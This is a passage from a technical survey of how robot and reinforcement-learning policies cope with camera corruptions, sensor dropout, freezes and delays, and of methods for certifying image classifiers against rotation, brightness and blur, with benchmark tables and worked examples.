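| Model | Clean | Occlusion | Shadow | Camera shake | Camera shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 41.5, 17.5, 7.5 | 67.5, 66, 65 | 66.5, 59.5, 25 | 58.5, 43, 29.5 |
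| π0.5 | 97 | 62, 45, 21.5 | 74, 75.5, 74 | 72, 63, 23.5 | 68.5, 46, 31.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95 | 57, 41.5, 20.5 | 63, 63, 62.5 | 66, 64, 31.5 | 63, 46, 29 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 52, 42, 19 | 65, 71.5, 66.5 | 67, 70.5, 42 | 66.5, 62.5, 49.5 |
| UniVLA | 79 | 28, 18, 8 | 52.5, 52, 37 | 56, 53, 27.5 | 46, 28, 24.5 |

The clean scores are a poor baseline, because even trivial changes lower them by more than 20 points. Compressing the image at JPEG quality 90, which is hard to notice, lowered π0.5's score from 97% to 74.5%. Adding one irrelevant object lowered it to 75.5%, but with five it was 93%. Chen and colleagues do not explain the initial drop, so it is safer to compare the severity levels with each other. Each figure comes from 200 episodes, which gives a standard error of roughly three points.

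On that basis, shadow does almost no harm to four of the five models, even when the main light is cut to a third of its strength. A steady camera shift does more damage at each level. Camera shake has little effect on most models up to 2.8° but sharply reduces success at 8.4°.

Occlusion was on average the most damaging of all 22 changes in the benchmark. A moved camera still shows the object somewhere in the image, so more training can help, but a mask can hide the object completely. The policy then needs another view or a memory of where the object was.

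Blur affects the models very differently. Strong motion blur cut OpenVLA-OFT's score to 2% and π0.5's to 0.5%, while TBD-VLA's stayed at about 65% at every blur level. The clean scores of π0.5 and TBD-VLA differ by 1.5 points, so a developer who compared only those would miss the 64-point gap under strong blur.

### Changes that begin in mid-episode

In most of these tests the change is there from the first image, but a real camera may slip halfway through a task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, ran 8,000 pairs of episodes with each of 14 policies. Both episodes in a pair start with identical actions, but in one of them something changes when the gripper first comes close to the object and stays changed until the end. The difference in success therefore comes from the change, not from an unlucky start.

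Every policy's success rate fell after the change, by 11 to 26 percentage points. Policies failed between 21% and 56% of the episodes they would otherwise have completed. Moving the target or its destination, shifting the camera, and adding sensor noise did the most harm, while new lighting or textures usually did much less. Sensor noise cut the success rate of one policy, Fast-WAM, from 43.4% to 0.3%.

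For three policies the researchers also applied the same camera shift at the very start.

| Policy | No shift | Shift from the start | Shift in mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three did better when the shift came later, because the robot had already made progress from a familiar viewpoint. Tests that alter the scene from the start may therefore overstate the harm from a fault that arises late in a task. The later shift helped X-VLA only modestly, and its success rate remained far below normal. When the researchers reduced the shift to a quarter of its size, X-VLA's success rate rose to 36.0% with the shift present from the start and 51.7% with the shift introduced mid-task.

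The mid-task camera shift turned 66 of HiMem-WAM's successes into failures and 67 of its failures into successes, so it affected individual outcomes even though the average score stayed about the same.

Looking at the scene more often did not solve the problem. These policies plan several actions at once and carry them out before they process another image. Across four policies, success after the change stayed 11 to 23 points below normal at every interval tested between images. X-VLA did worse with more frequent images, succeeding 10.8% of the time with a new image every two actions and 39.2% with one every 16.

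### Restoring the image first

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and repairs its input. Zhang and colleagues tried this with X-VLA on 300 cases of sensor noise. A program checks the quality of each image and, if necessary, removes noise and fills in damaged areas. The program receives neither a clean reference image nor a signal that a fault has begun.

| Processing | No added noise | Noise from mid-task |
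|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Restoration of every image | 68.3% | 47.3% |
| Restoration after a quality check | 67.0% | 47.7% |

Restoration with the check recovered about a quarter of the 26 points lost to the noise. It turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, so restoring images can also make the policy fail. There was no clear difference between using the check and restoring every image. Neither version lowered success in the episodes without added noise, unlike the filters in *RoAd-RL*, which badly degraded a driving agent's performance.

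This kind of repair works only on damaged images. A displaced camera may still produce a sharp image, with nothing to denoise or fill in. The diffusion model DMBP could undo larger rotations and shifts only after extra training on examples of them. A restored image may also look convincing but be wrong, for instance if the program fills the area behind a speck of dirt with empty table when an object is there.

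### What simulated corruptions leave out

Most of these benchmarks apply one change at a time, but one real cause often produces several at once. In dim light, a camera may lengthen its exposure, which blurs motion, or amplify its signal, which adds noise. A simulator that only dims the light produces neither effect. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success was lower than it would be if the effects were independent. Stone and colleagues had found a similar result in 2021.

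Simulated tests also tend to leave one sensor unaffected. In practice, a knock can displace both the wrist camera and the other camera, and dust can settle on both lenses. Scores that depend on an untouched wrist camera are weak evidence of how an agent would handle such common-cause failures.

The few real-robot results suggest that lighting may matter more outside the simulator. *ΔWAM* tested policies on two robot platforms under coloured lamps. On a task that involved moving ingredients, π0.5 averaged a progress score of 0.73 in normal light, 0.53 in red light and 0.10 in green light, although it succeeded 96.9% of the time under LIBERO-Plus's simulated lighting changes. The ΔWAM policy scored 0.63, 0.73 and 0.60 in the same three conditions. Each score averages only three trials, so the exact values are uncertain, but π0.5's drop in green light is large enough to make the simulated result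 look optimistic.

None of the benchmarks estimates how often each corruption occurs in use. Chen and colleagues weight all 22 changes equally but note that different weights might suit a particular deployment. A robot in a bright factory with a firmly mounted camera might get dirt on the camera every day and a change of viewpoint once a year, so its operator would learn more from the occlusion scores than from an overall average.

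## What happens when a sensor goes silent, freezes or reports late?

Agents can learn to work with sensors that go silent, freeze or report late if they are trained with those faults. Few experiments show what happens when such a fault first appears after training, although most real faults do. The main remedies are removing sensors at random during training, giving the policy a memory, and predicting the present state from old readings. None of the experiments below includes a certified agent.

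### Learning with a faulty sensor

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran an early systematic test with their Real-World RL suite, which adds faults to simulated control tasks. They used two learning algorithms for continuous actions, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The agents receive between 5 and 78 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than camera images.

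The researchers varied the probability that a reading fails at a given step, from 0 to 0.7, and the length of each failure, up to 50 steps. A stuck reading repeats its last value, and a dropped reading becomes zero. Each reading fails independently of the others. In separate runs, every observation arrived up to 20 steps late.

The agents trained with the fault present for all 30,000 episodes, and each score is an average over the last 100. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent can learn a task with a faulty sensor, not what happens when a sensor fails on an agent that learned with working ones. An agent trained with the fault can find a way of walking that tolerates it. But faults also make learning harder, so an agent that learned on clean readings might cope with a rare fault better than one that never learned to walk well.

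Stuck and dropped readings both lowered final performance significantly. At low fault rates, stuck readings did less harm, although, as the researchers point out, the agent loses the same information in both cases. This is probably because stuck readings produce smaller errors. If the braking car from earlier sections misses a single reading at 48 m, a stuck sensor repeats the previous value of 50 m, which is wrong by 2 m, while a dropped reading is recorded as zero, which is wrong by 48 m. The advantage disappears in a long freeze, as the old value gets further from the true distance.

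A zero can also be useful, because if a working sensor never reads exactly zero, the network can detect the fault from one observation, whereas a frozen value looks normal.

### Training with sensors removed

Dropout training removes a whole sensor at random, so that the policy learns to act without it. In *Learning End-to-End Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) applied this to a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They also penalised the policy for choosing different actions with different sets of sensors, because the car can jerk when it switches abruptly from one set to another.

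For a robot with two cameras that learns by imitation, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a recorded moment: both images and the action that the demonstrator took.
2. Remove each camera's features with a probability of 10%. If both would go, keep one.
3. Compute the policy's action from what is left.
4. Adjust the weights to bring that action closer to the demonstrator's.

The weights on the removed camera's input don't change in step 4, because an input of zero has no effect on the output. The correction changes only the rest of the network, which must rely on the other camera as effectively as it can.

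A network that only combines its inputs can fail badly without such training. Suppose the braking car has two range sensors, and its network adds half of one reading to half of the other. At 40 m the sum is 20 + 20 = 40 m. If one sensor drops out and the software fills in zero, the sum is 20 m, and the car brakes 10 m too early. The later layers can't correct this, because two working sensors at 20 m would produce the same sum.

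Dropout training can't fix this network. If training removes each sensor 10% of the time, but never both at once, the best equal weights in the least-squares sense rise only from 0.5 to 0.53. At 40 m, the network then estimates about 42 m with both sensors and 21 m with one. To do better, it has to use different weights when a sensor is missing, which requires either a nonlinear layer that can detect the zero or an extra input that marks the sensor as absent.

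An attention layer is one way to change the weights from moment to moment. It gives each input i a score $u_i$ and computes a weighted average with the weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

If both range sensors score 3, each gets a weight of 0.5. If one drops out and its score falls to 0, the weights become 0.95 and 0.05, and the estimate at a true range of 40 m is 38 m. This result depends on the missing sensor getting a low score, but a stuck sensor could score as high as a working one.

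Akin, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Cooperation*, compared the two designs, attention and joined inputs, in a simulated maze where two agents must both reach a beacon. One agent sees the walls but not the beacon, and the other hears the beacon but sees nothing. The researchers trained a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop, and used it to train the agents. At test time, they set the sound to zero at a random half of the steps. Success fell from 91.4% to 85.2% with attention and from 82.1% to 30.9% with joined inputs.

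Akin and colleagues credit the world model's memory, which can retain an estimate of the beacon's position during the gaps. But both versions have the same recurrent core, so memory alone can't explain the difference between them.

The result also needs independent confirmation. According to the paper, each agent acts only on its own observations at test time. If so, the agent that sees could not find an invisible beacon, and the layer that combines the two agents' inputs would have nothing to combine. The preprint also lists Banaras Hindu University in Ulhasnagar instead of Varanasi, which is another reason for caution.

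### Removing cameras from a robot policy

The evidence for camera dropout is more detailed. In *LA-JEPA*, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small robot policy with the 10% procedure described above. When they removed camera dropout from the final recipe, success on LIBERO-Plus, the altered-scene benchmark described in the previous section, fell from 79.5% to 75.5%, while success on the unaltered tasks stayed the same.

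The choice of camera mattered much more in an earlier version of the policy.

| Cameras removed in training | Success, camera moved | Success, sensor noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera only | 11.4% | 42.0% |
| Either camera | 43.8% | 67.1% |

Removing only the wrist camera during training encourages a policy to rely on the scene camera, which is the only one that LIBERO-Plus moves. Removing either camera forces the policy to work from the wrist camera alone at times, which is probably why it helped so much. But the policy trained with either camera removed also lost a camera in 19% of examples instead of 10%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which camera was removed.

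The gain shrank to 4 points in the final recipe because other training methods provide some of the same protection. Adding altered training images to dropout of either camera raised success with a moved camera to 74.6%, although that policy also trained for longer. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, Clémente and colleagues found no reliable effect of camera dropout in the final recipe.

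These tests alter what a camera sees but never switch one off. They show that dropout training makes a policy depend less on any one view, but they don't measure how well the policy would work with a dead camera.

The same paper reports a flaw in LIBERO-Plus that affects the comparisons in the previous section. For 8,493 of the 10,030 altered tasks, the released software appends the alteration's settings to the robot's instruction, so a policy may receive "put it in the basket" followed by numbers describing the camera. Correcting the instructions raised Fast-WAM's score from 51.5% to 70.8% and Cosmos Policy's from 80.8% to 84.9%. Some of the failures in published scores are therefore due to garbled instructions. The 4-point gain from camera dropout was also measured on the uncorrected version.

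### Giving the policy a memory

A policy with a memory can use earlier observations to bridge a gap. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, added a recurrent layer to the Atari DQN and tested it on games with a flickering screen. When agents trained only on complete screens were tested with flicker, the recurrent agent lost less of its score than the plain DQN. Few other tests use a fault that was absent from training.

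Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, separate the memory from the policy. The memory produces a belief, a list of numbers that summarises what the robot has observed so far, and the policy chooses its action from the belief instead of the raw observation. In the simpler of two versions, the memory h changes at each step according to

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_o o_t + b).$$

When an observation is missing, $o_t$ is all zeros, so the middle term is zero. The learned weights $W_h$ then determine how the memory changes from its previous value.

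The memory first learns from recorded demonstrations with some observations hidden. A penalty for wrong actions trains it to provide the information the policy needs, and a penalty for failing to reconstruct the observation trains it to keep track of the scene. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy and the memory together for each task.

Noronha and Liang report that MEMBOT kept 65% to 80% of its peak performance when half the observations were missing, compared with 10% to 30% for the baselines. The tests used ten simulated robot-arm tasks.

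As with other independent random faults, the gaps in such a test are short. If each observation has a 50% chance of being missing, gaps last two steps on average, and only about one in 500 lasts ten steps or more. A high score shows that the memory can handle brief gaps, but a sensor that stays silent for a minute is a much harder problem.

DMBP is the diffusion model that restored corrupted game images in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Yang and Xu (2024) originally designed it for lists of sensor readings and policies trained on recorded data. The model starts from a noisy guess at the current state and removes the noise in several steps, guided by the recent history. The policy then acts on the reconstructed state and needs no retraining. Yang and Xu also tested the model with random combinations of readings missing at once and report that it coped well.

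Each reconstruction becomes part of the history for the next one, so a small error can grow from step to step. DMBP's training therefore penalises the error over several steps, not just one. But no training can recover an event that left no trace in any reading, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road when a car's only camera has failed.

### Deciding with old observations

A policy can partly make up for latency if it knows what the agent has done since the measurement.

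Suppose a warehouse robot moves 1 m forward or back at each step, and its position readings arrive three steps late. If the latest reading is 10 m, the robot is at 13 m if it has moved forward three times, and at 7 m if it has moved back three times. A policy that uses only the reading has to treat the two cases alike, as with the frozen range sensor.

The solution is to add the recent actions to the policy's input. With a delay of d steps, the augmented state is

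$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ a_{t-d+1},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1}).$$

It contains the last state that the sensors have reported and every action since. After the agent takes action $a_t$, the next augmented state is

$$x_{t+1} = (s_{t-d+1},\ a_{t-d+1},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1},\ a_t).$$

The only new observed state in $x_{t+1}$ is $s_{t-d+1}$, and its distribution depends only on $s_{t-d}$ and $a_{t-d}$, which are both in $x_t$. The rest of $x_{t+1}$ consists of actions already in $x_t$, plus $a_t$. So $x_t$ and $a_t$ determine the distribution of $x_{t+1}$, and the expected reward also depends only on them. This makes a decision problem with a constant delay an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state, and standard learning algorithms apply to it.

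The drawback is that the augmented state can become very large. With 1,000 possible states, 5 actions and a delay of $d$ steps, there are $1{,}000 \times 5^d$ augmented states, which is 125,000 for a delay of 3 steps and almost 10 billion for a delay of 10. When actions are continuous, the input grows only in proportion to the delay, but the growth is still considerable. The table shows how many numbers the policy would need as input in the four tasks from the Real-World RL suite.

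| Task | Readings | Numbers per action | Input, no delay | Input, 3 steps | Input, 9 steps | Input, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 5 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| Two-legged walker | 18 | 6 | 18 | 36 | 72 | 138 |
| Four-legged robot | 78 | 12 | 78 | 114 | 186 | 318 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 21 | 67 | 130 | 256 | 487 |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that performance fell as observations arrived later, and that a delay between choosing an action and carrying it out did similar damage. Both delays add steps between a measurement and the response to it. Late rewards did much less harm. Except on difficult tasks such as the humanoid, performance fell clearly only when rewards arrived about 100 steps late.

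Their networks had no memory, and the paper doesn't mention adding past actions to the input, so the scores may overstate the unavoidable damage from a delay. Without randomness, the augmented state determines the present state exactly, and a perfect policy would lose almost nothing after the first few steps. If there is randomness, such as gusts of wind, some of the loss is unavoidable.

A sensor can also report too rarely, so the agent must act on the same observation for several steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated a similar problem, a computer too slow to process every observation, by making agents repeat each action up to 20 times. Performance generally fell as the repeats increased. How much delay an agent can tolerate depends on the machine as well as the policy. The four-legged robot coped better than the walker or the pole on the cart, although it has more readings and more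 joints to control. The researchers attribute this to its natural stability.

### Holding the last reading or predicting the present

Software can use the recent actions to estimate the present state and give the policy that estimate instead of the whole list. The simpler alternative is to keep using the last reading until a new one arrives.

For example, a car at 30 m/s may approach one ahead at 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 20 m every second. The range sensor goes silent just as the car ahead starts to brake at 5 m/s². Holding the last reading ignores all movement since then. Predicting the gap from the last known speeds accounts for the 20 m/s closing speed but not the braking.

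| Time since last reading | Error if held | Error if predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 6.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 s | 22.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 50 m | 10 m |

Prediction is much better over short gaps, but its error grows with the square of the gap's length. After two seconds the prediction is off by 10 m, which could easily cause a crash.

*SwingRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on a robot that lowers a block hanging from four cables onto upright pins. The robot tracks the block with cameras whose images may arrive late or not at all. The system estimates the block's current position ten times a second.

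1. It takes the newest image that has arrived and works out its age. In steps, the age equals the normal delay if an image has just arrived, and otherwise grows by one at each step.
2. It starts from the block's state in that image and applies a learned model once for each command since then, $\tilde s_{k+1} = \tilde s_k + \Delta(\tilde s_k, a_k)$, where Δ is the predicted change.
3. It replaces the predicted position and speed of the robot's own arm with current measurements, which arrive without delay.
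4. It passes the result to a conventional controller and to a learned policy that makes limited corrections to the controller's commands.

When a new image arrives, the prediction starts again from there, so most of the earlier error disappears.

Holding the last image can be dangerous when the load is swinging. The robot's cables are normally 0.5 m long, and a simple pendulum of that length swings back and forth in about 1.4 s. The longest delay in training is 0.2 s. If the block swings 50 mm to either side, it can be up to 43 mm from where it was 0.2 s ago, and the pins are only 10 mm across. If five images in a row also go missing, the latest one is 0.7 s old, which is half a period. The block is then on the opposite side and moving in the opposite direction, so a controller that tries to damp the motion in the old image would make the real swing larger.

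In the hardest simulated setting, with strong gusts and lost images, SwingRL succeeded in 69.5% of attempts by a strict standard and 77.3% by a looser one. Every baseline was at least 60 percentage points lower. On a real robot, SwingRL succeeded 90% of the time without further training.

The 60-point margin reflects more than prediction, because SwingRL also combines a conventional controller with a learned one and uses a staged training schedule. When Wang and colleagues varied the prediction model separately, the results supported the idea that it helps keep success up as more images go missing. The model also receives the cable length, the block's mass and the wind, which the researchers measured on the real robot. A construction crane in changing wind might not have such good measurements.

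### Unannounced faults

SwingRL can measure an image's age because a late or lost image leaves a visible gap. But a frozen camera may keep sending the same picture with new time stamps, which leaves no gap. The system then treats each copy as new and restarts its prediction from the same old position, so its estimate never gets more than 0.2 s ahead of the frozen picture, however long the freeze lasts. Prediction therefore needs a separate alarm to detect the freeze.

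Dropout training has the same limitation. It trains a policy to work without a sensor, but a stuck sensor still supplies numbers, and the policy can't be expected to ignore them unless it can detect that they are wrong. A policy trained with stuck readings might learn to detect them, for example by comparing the frozen joint angle with the robot's other movements. The Real-World RL suite could test this, but the published experiments report only the agents' performance, not how they dealt with the fault.

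In one test, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took D4PG agents trained under normal conditions and changed the robots' physical properties, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the ground. Many of the agents failed completely. The researchers didn't repeat the test with sensor faults. A direct test of unexpected sensor faults would start pairs of episodes identically, as *LIBERO-MAX* does, and freeze or delay a sensor halfway through one episode in each pair.

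### Several faults at once

The suite also combines its difficulties. The easy combination delays observations and actions by three steps and rewards by ten, adds a little noise to observations and actions, and gives each reading a 1% chance of sticking and a 1% chance of dropping out for one step. It also varies the robot's body slightly and adds ten meaningless readings. Each change alone left the agents close to their best performance. The table gives D4PG's scores out of 1,000 with all the changes combined.

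| Task | None | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did about as badly overall. On the humanoid it scored 788 without any difficulties and 1 in the easy combination.

Small losses can add up to a large one even if the faults don't interact. The easy combination contains nine changes, and if each left an agent with 95% of its score, all nine together would leave 63%. D4PG kept 56% with the pole and 52% with the walker, not far below that. It kept only 11% with the humanoid, so the changes probably make one another worse there. The scores don't show how much of the damage comes from the sensors, since the combination also changes rewards, actions and the robot's body.

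Even in the easy combination, at least one of the humanoid's 67 readings is missing at about half of all steps. In the hard combination, each failure has a 10% chance of starting and lasts ten steps, so more than half of all readings are missing or stuck at any time.

But the readings still fail independently, so the suite would almost never produce a common-cause failure, such as a broken cable that silences a whole group of sensors. Dropout training for cameras has a similar gap, because it always keeps at least one view. If a power failure blacks out both of the robot's cameras, La-JEPA's policy receives an input that never occurred in its training.

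## Can a certificate cover rotation, brightness and blur?

A certificate can cover rotation, brightness and some kinds of blur, because a formula with a few adjustable numbers describes each of them. Researchers have certified image classifiers against such changes since about 2019, in some cases for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. Certificates for controllers are rarer. Glare, rain and dirt are harder to cover because no agreed formula describes their effect on an image.

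### A range of settings instead of a ball

An ℓ∞ ball lets each of the 7,056 pixels in an Atari image change on its own. When the light changes, the pixels brighten together, and a single number, the offset β, determines the whole image. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, therefore certify a network over a range of settings. If g(x, κ) is the image that a transformation makes from x at the setting κ, the property to prove is

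$$\pi(g(x,\kappa)) = \pi(x)\quad\text{for every } \kappa\in K.$$

K might contain every brightness offset from −20 to 20 grey levels. The ℓ∞ ball is the special case in which each pixel has its own offset.

For example, a neuron might compute pixel 1 minus pixel 2. Adding the same offset of up to 20 grey levels to both pixels leaves its output unchanged. An ℓ∞ ball with a radius of 20 grey levels also contains images in which pixel 1 rises by 20 and pixel 2 falls by 20, which changes the output by 40. Even the usual Atari radius of one grey level allows a change of 2. A uniform shift of 20 levels is therefore easier to certify than the one-level ball, although it moves the image 20 times as far as that radius permits.

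More generally, a neuron with weights $w_i$ changes by at most $20\,|\sum_i w_i|$ under the offset and by up to $20\sum_i |w_i|$ in the ball. The two bounds are equal only if all the weights have the same sign.

The proof works only if the bounding method tracks that both pixels depend on the same β. Plain interval bounds treat the two pixels as independent, so they again allow the neuron's output to vary by 40. Mohapatra and colleagues put the transformation in front of the network as an extra layer, so the input is β instead of the image. They then bound each neuron by straight-line functions of β. The two pixels become $p_1+\beta$ and $p_2+\beta$, and β cancels in the difference.

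The extra layer can also reproduce the cut-off at 255. If pixel 1 is 250 and pixel 2 is 100, an offset of 20 gives 255 and 120, so their difference falls from 150 to 135. Two ReLUs are enough, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 255) leaves v unchanged between 0 and 255, raises lower values to 0 and reduces higher values to 255.

The gain over an ℓ∞ ball can be more than 500-fold. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Mohapatra and colleagues certified changes in lightness of 0.244 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.00043 when they enclosed the same changes in an ℓ∞ ball. A search for failures found them at 0.263 on average, so there was little room to improve on 0.244.

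Some changes can be checked without bounds, by running the network on every possible image. If an image can move by at most one pixel along each axis, there are only nine images to test, including the original. This covers the one-pixel shift that no useful ℓ∞ certificate could. Brightness offsets of whole grey levels from −20 to 20 give 41 images, so a developer could test an Atari agent on most of the range in which one of Korkmaz's agents collapsed. Rotation can't be checked this way, because an angle can take infinitely many values and any finite set of test angles leaves gaps.

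### Bounding a rotated image

Each pixel in a rotated image takes its value from a point in the original that usually lies between pixels. Software interpolates this value, normally as a weighted average of the four pixels around the point. For a pixel 30 pixels from the centre, the point moves about half a pixel per degree. Over 10° it passes about five pixels, and if those pixels alternate between black and white, the value rises and falls several times. Any straight-line bound on the value over the whole range is then so loose that it is almost useless.

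DeepG, a method from 2019, computes its bounds in three steps, as Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain.

1. Rotate the image by a few sample angles. For each pixel, fit a straight line that lies below all the sampled values but as close to them as possible, and another line above them.
2. Calculate the fastest rate at which the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
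3. Use this rate to bound how far the value could cross the line between samples, and move the line by that amount.

Suppose a pixel has the values 100, 130 and 110 at 0°, 1° and 2°. The best lower line runs from 100 to 110. Suppose also that the gap between the pixel's value and this line can change by at most 60 grey levels per degree. If step 3 checks the gap only at 1°, where it is 25, the gap could be as low as 25 − 60 = −35 at the ends of the range, so the line must move down by 35 levels. If step 3 divides the range into 20 equal parts and checks the middle of each, every angle is within 0.05° of a check, so the gap can be at most 3 levels lower than the smallest one found.

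Splitting the range of angles and certifying each piece separately makes the linear bounds fit better. It is also necessary because, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove, a single pass with such bounds can certify a set of images only if the classifier also gives the same label to every weighted average of them. The average of a handwritten 1 over all angles is a blurred disc, which a classifier need not label as a 1. A single pass over a wide range can therefore fail even if the classifier recognises every rotated image.

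Splitting the range of rotations into smaller pieces raises the share of images that can be certified. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, rotated by up to 30° either way, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of the images with pieces of 6° and 98% with pieces of 1°. The classifier was right on 98% of the unrotated images, so even smaller pieces could not improve the result. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with several line segments instead of one. In a comparison by Cohen and colleagues, this method certified 91% of the images with pieces of 6°.

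Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It took 0.4 seconds per digit, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG, and certified the same share of digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the time fell from 40 minutes to 2 seconds. Part of this gain comes from the hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor.

Mohapatra and colleagues' method also depends on splitting to certify rotation. On one CIFAR-10 network, it certified rotations of up to 0.006° on average without splitting and 14.8° with it, while the search for failures found none below 37.5° on average. On a network for German traffic signs, splitting raised the average only from 31.5° to 33.4°. These tests used randomly chosen wrong answers, so certificates against all wrong answers might cover smaller angles.

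### Voting over random rotations

The second approach leaves the network's internal calculations alone. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, turn the image by many random angles, run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer. The angles follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, the outcome of the vote stays the same for every further rotation up to

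$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 30°, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 38°, and a vote of 75% to 25% gives 20°.

The guarantee holds because turning the camera by an angle γ only moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to γ. The two curves overlap heavily when γ is small compared with σ, so the shares of the vote can't change much. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's size or design, so the method also works with large networks.

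The certificate requires rotations to add up, but on a pixel grid they don't quite. Turning an image by 10° and then by 20° interpolates twice, so the result differs slightly from a single 30° turn. Fischer and colleagues bound the ℓ2 length of this difference, then make the classifier robust to errors of that length by adding a second vote over copies with random pixel noise. Each random angle therefore needs thousands of noisy copies. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took at least 750,000 runs of the network and about 90 seconds, which is far too slow for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

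Unlike DeepG's bounds, these certificates can be wrong. The program estimates the vote shares from a limited number of samples, so Fischer and colleagues state each certificate with 99% confidence. At ten certificates per second, that allows one false certificate every ten seconds on average, though more samples would lower the risk.

In their main variant, the bound on the interpolation error is also an estimate, and it held for 97% to 99% of images in most of the tests. On the larger ImageNet photographs, finding the worst error over all angles took too long, so they used the largest error from ten random angles. The certificate then formally covers only rotations that were not chosen by an attacker, a restriction that matters less for a loose camera mount than for an attack.

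The table compares certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier provably gets right at every angle in the range. SPT is Fischer and colleagues' voting method, with an error bound that holds for 99% of images. The SPT results are the ones they published after fixing a bug in an earlier version.

| Method | Images | Rotation | Accuracy without rotation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
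| Super-DeepG | MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% |
| SPT | MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 85% |
| SPT | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 56% | 25% |
| SPT | Restricted ImageNet, 10 classes | ±30° | 78% | 50% |
| SPT | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ±30° | 38% | 6% |

The table doesn't show which method is better, because the methods used different networks and each Super-DeepG figure comes from only 100 images. Both methods do worse on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°.

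If the camera has already slipped, the controller has only the rotated image, so any check must start from that image. A check over an ℓ∞ ball around a faulty reading also covers the true one, but the same approach fails for rotation because turning the image back does not restore the original pixels. Fischer and colleagues point out that methods like DeepG therefore show how often a classifier is robust on typical images, but do not guarantee its answer on the particular image it receives. One of their variants computes every original that could have produced the rotated image, which takes a lot of computation. A variant that needs less computation relies on the statistical error bound, and it certified the correct answer for 91 of 100 digits that an adversary had already rotated by up to 30°.

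### Blur

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, extend the vote to brightness, contrast, blur and several other changes. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another setting. Brightness offsets are resolvable as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 255. Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a bell-shaped weighted average of its surroundings, is also resolvable. The squared widths of successive blurs add up, so a blur of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 equals a single blur of 5.

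For Gaussian blur, they found that random amounts from an exponential distribution work better than amounts from a bell curve. The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the program adds random blur with a mean squared width of m, and the camera has already added a squared width of α. The total is never below α, and above α every value is $e^{\alpha/m}$ times as likely as it was without the camera's blur. The probability of a wrong answer can therefore grow by at most that factor. If it was at most $1-p_A$ before, the right answer still wins as long as

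$$(1-p_A)\,e^{\alpha/m} < \tfrac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha < m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}.$$

With $p_A$ = 95% and m = 4, the limit for α is 9.2, so the vote is safe against any Gaussian blur up to 3 pixels wide.

Rotation and scaling need a bound on the interpolation error here too. Li and colleagues calculate the error at many settings across the range and bound how much it can change between them, much as DeepG does. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30°, compared with 16% for the best result from Fischer and colleagues. Li and colleagues also trained their classifiers to give consistent answers under random changes, so the improvement may not come from the better error bound alone.

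Other kinds of blur don't fit this scheme. For instance, two passes of the median blur in Korkmaz's Atari tests are not generally equivalent to one pass with a larger block. *GSmooth* (2022) criticises earlier voting methods for relying on mathematical properties that most complex transformations lack, and proposes a more general voting method.

### Moving the camera

A rotation in the image plane is only one way for a camera to slip. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certify classifiers against changes in the camera's position and orientation in space. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u shows what was previously in column

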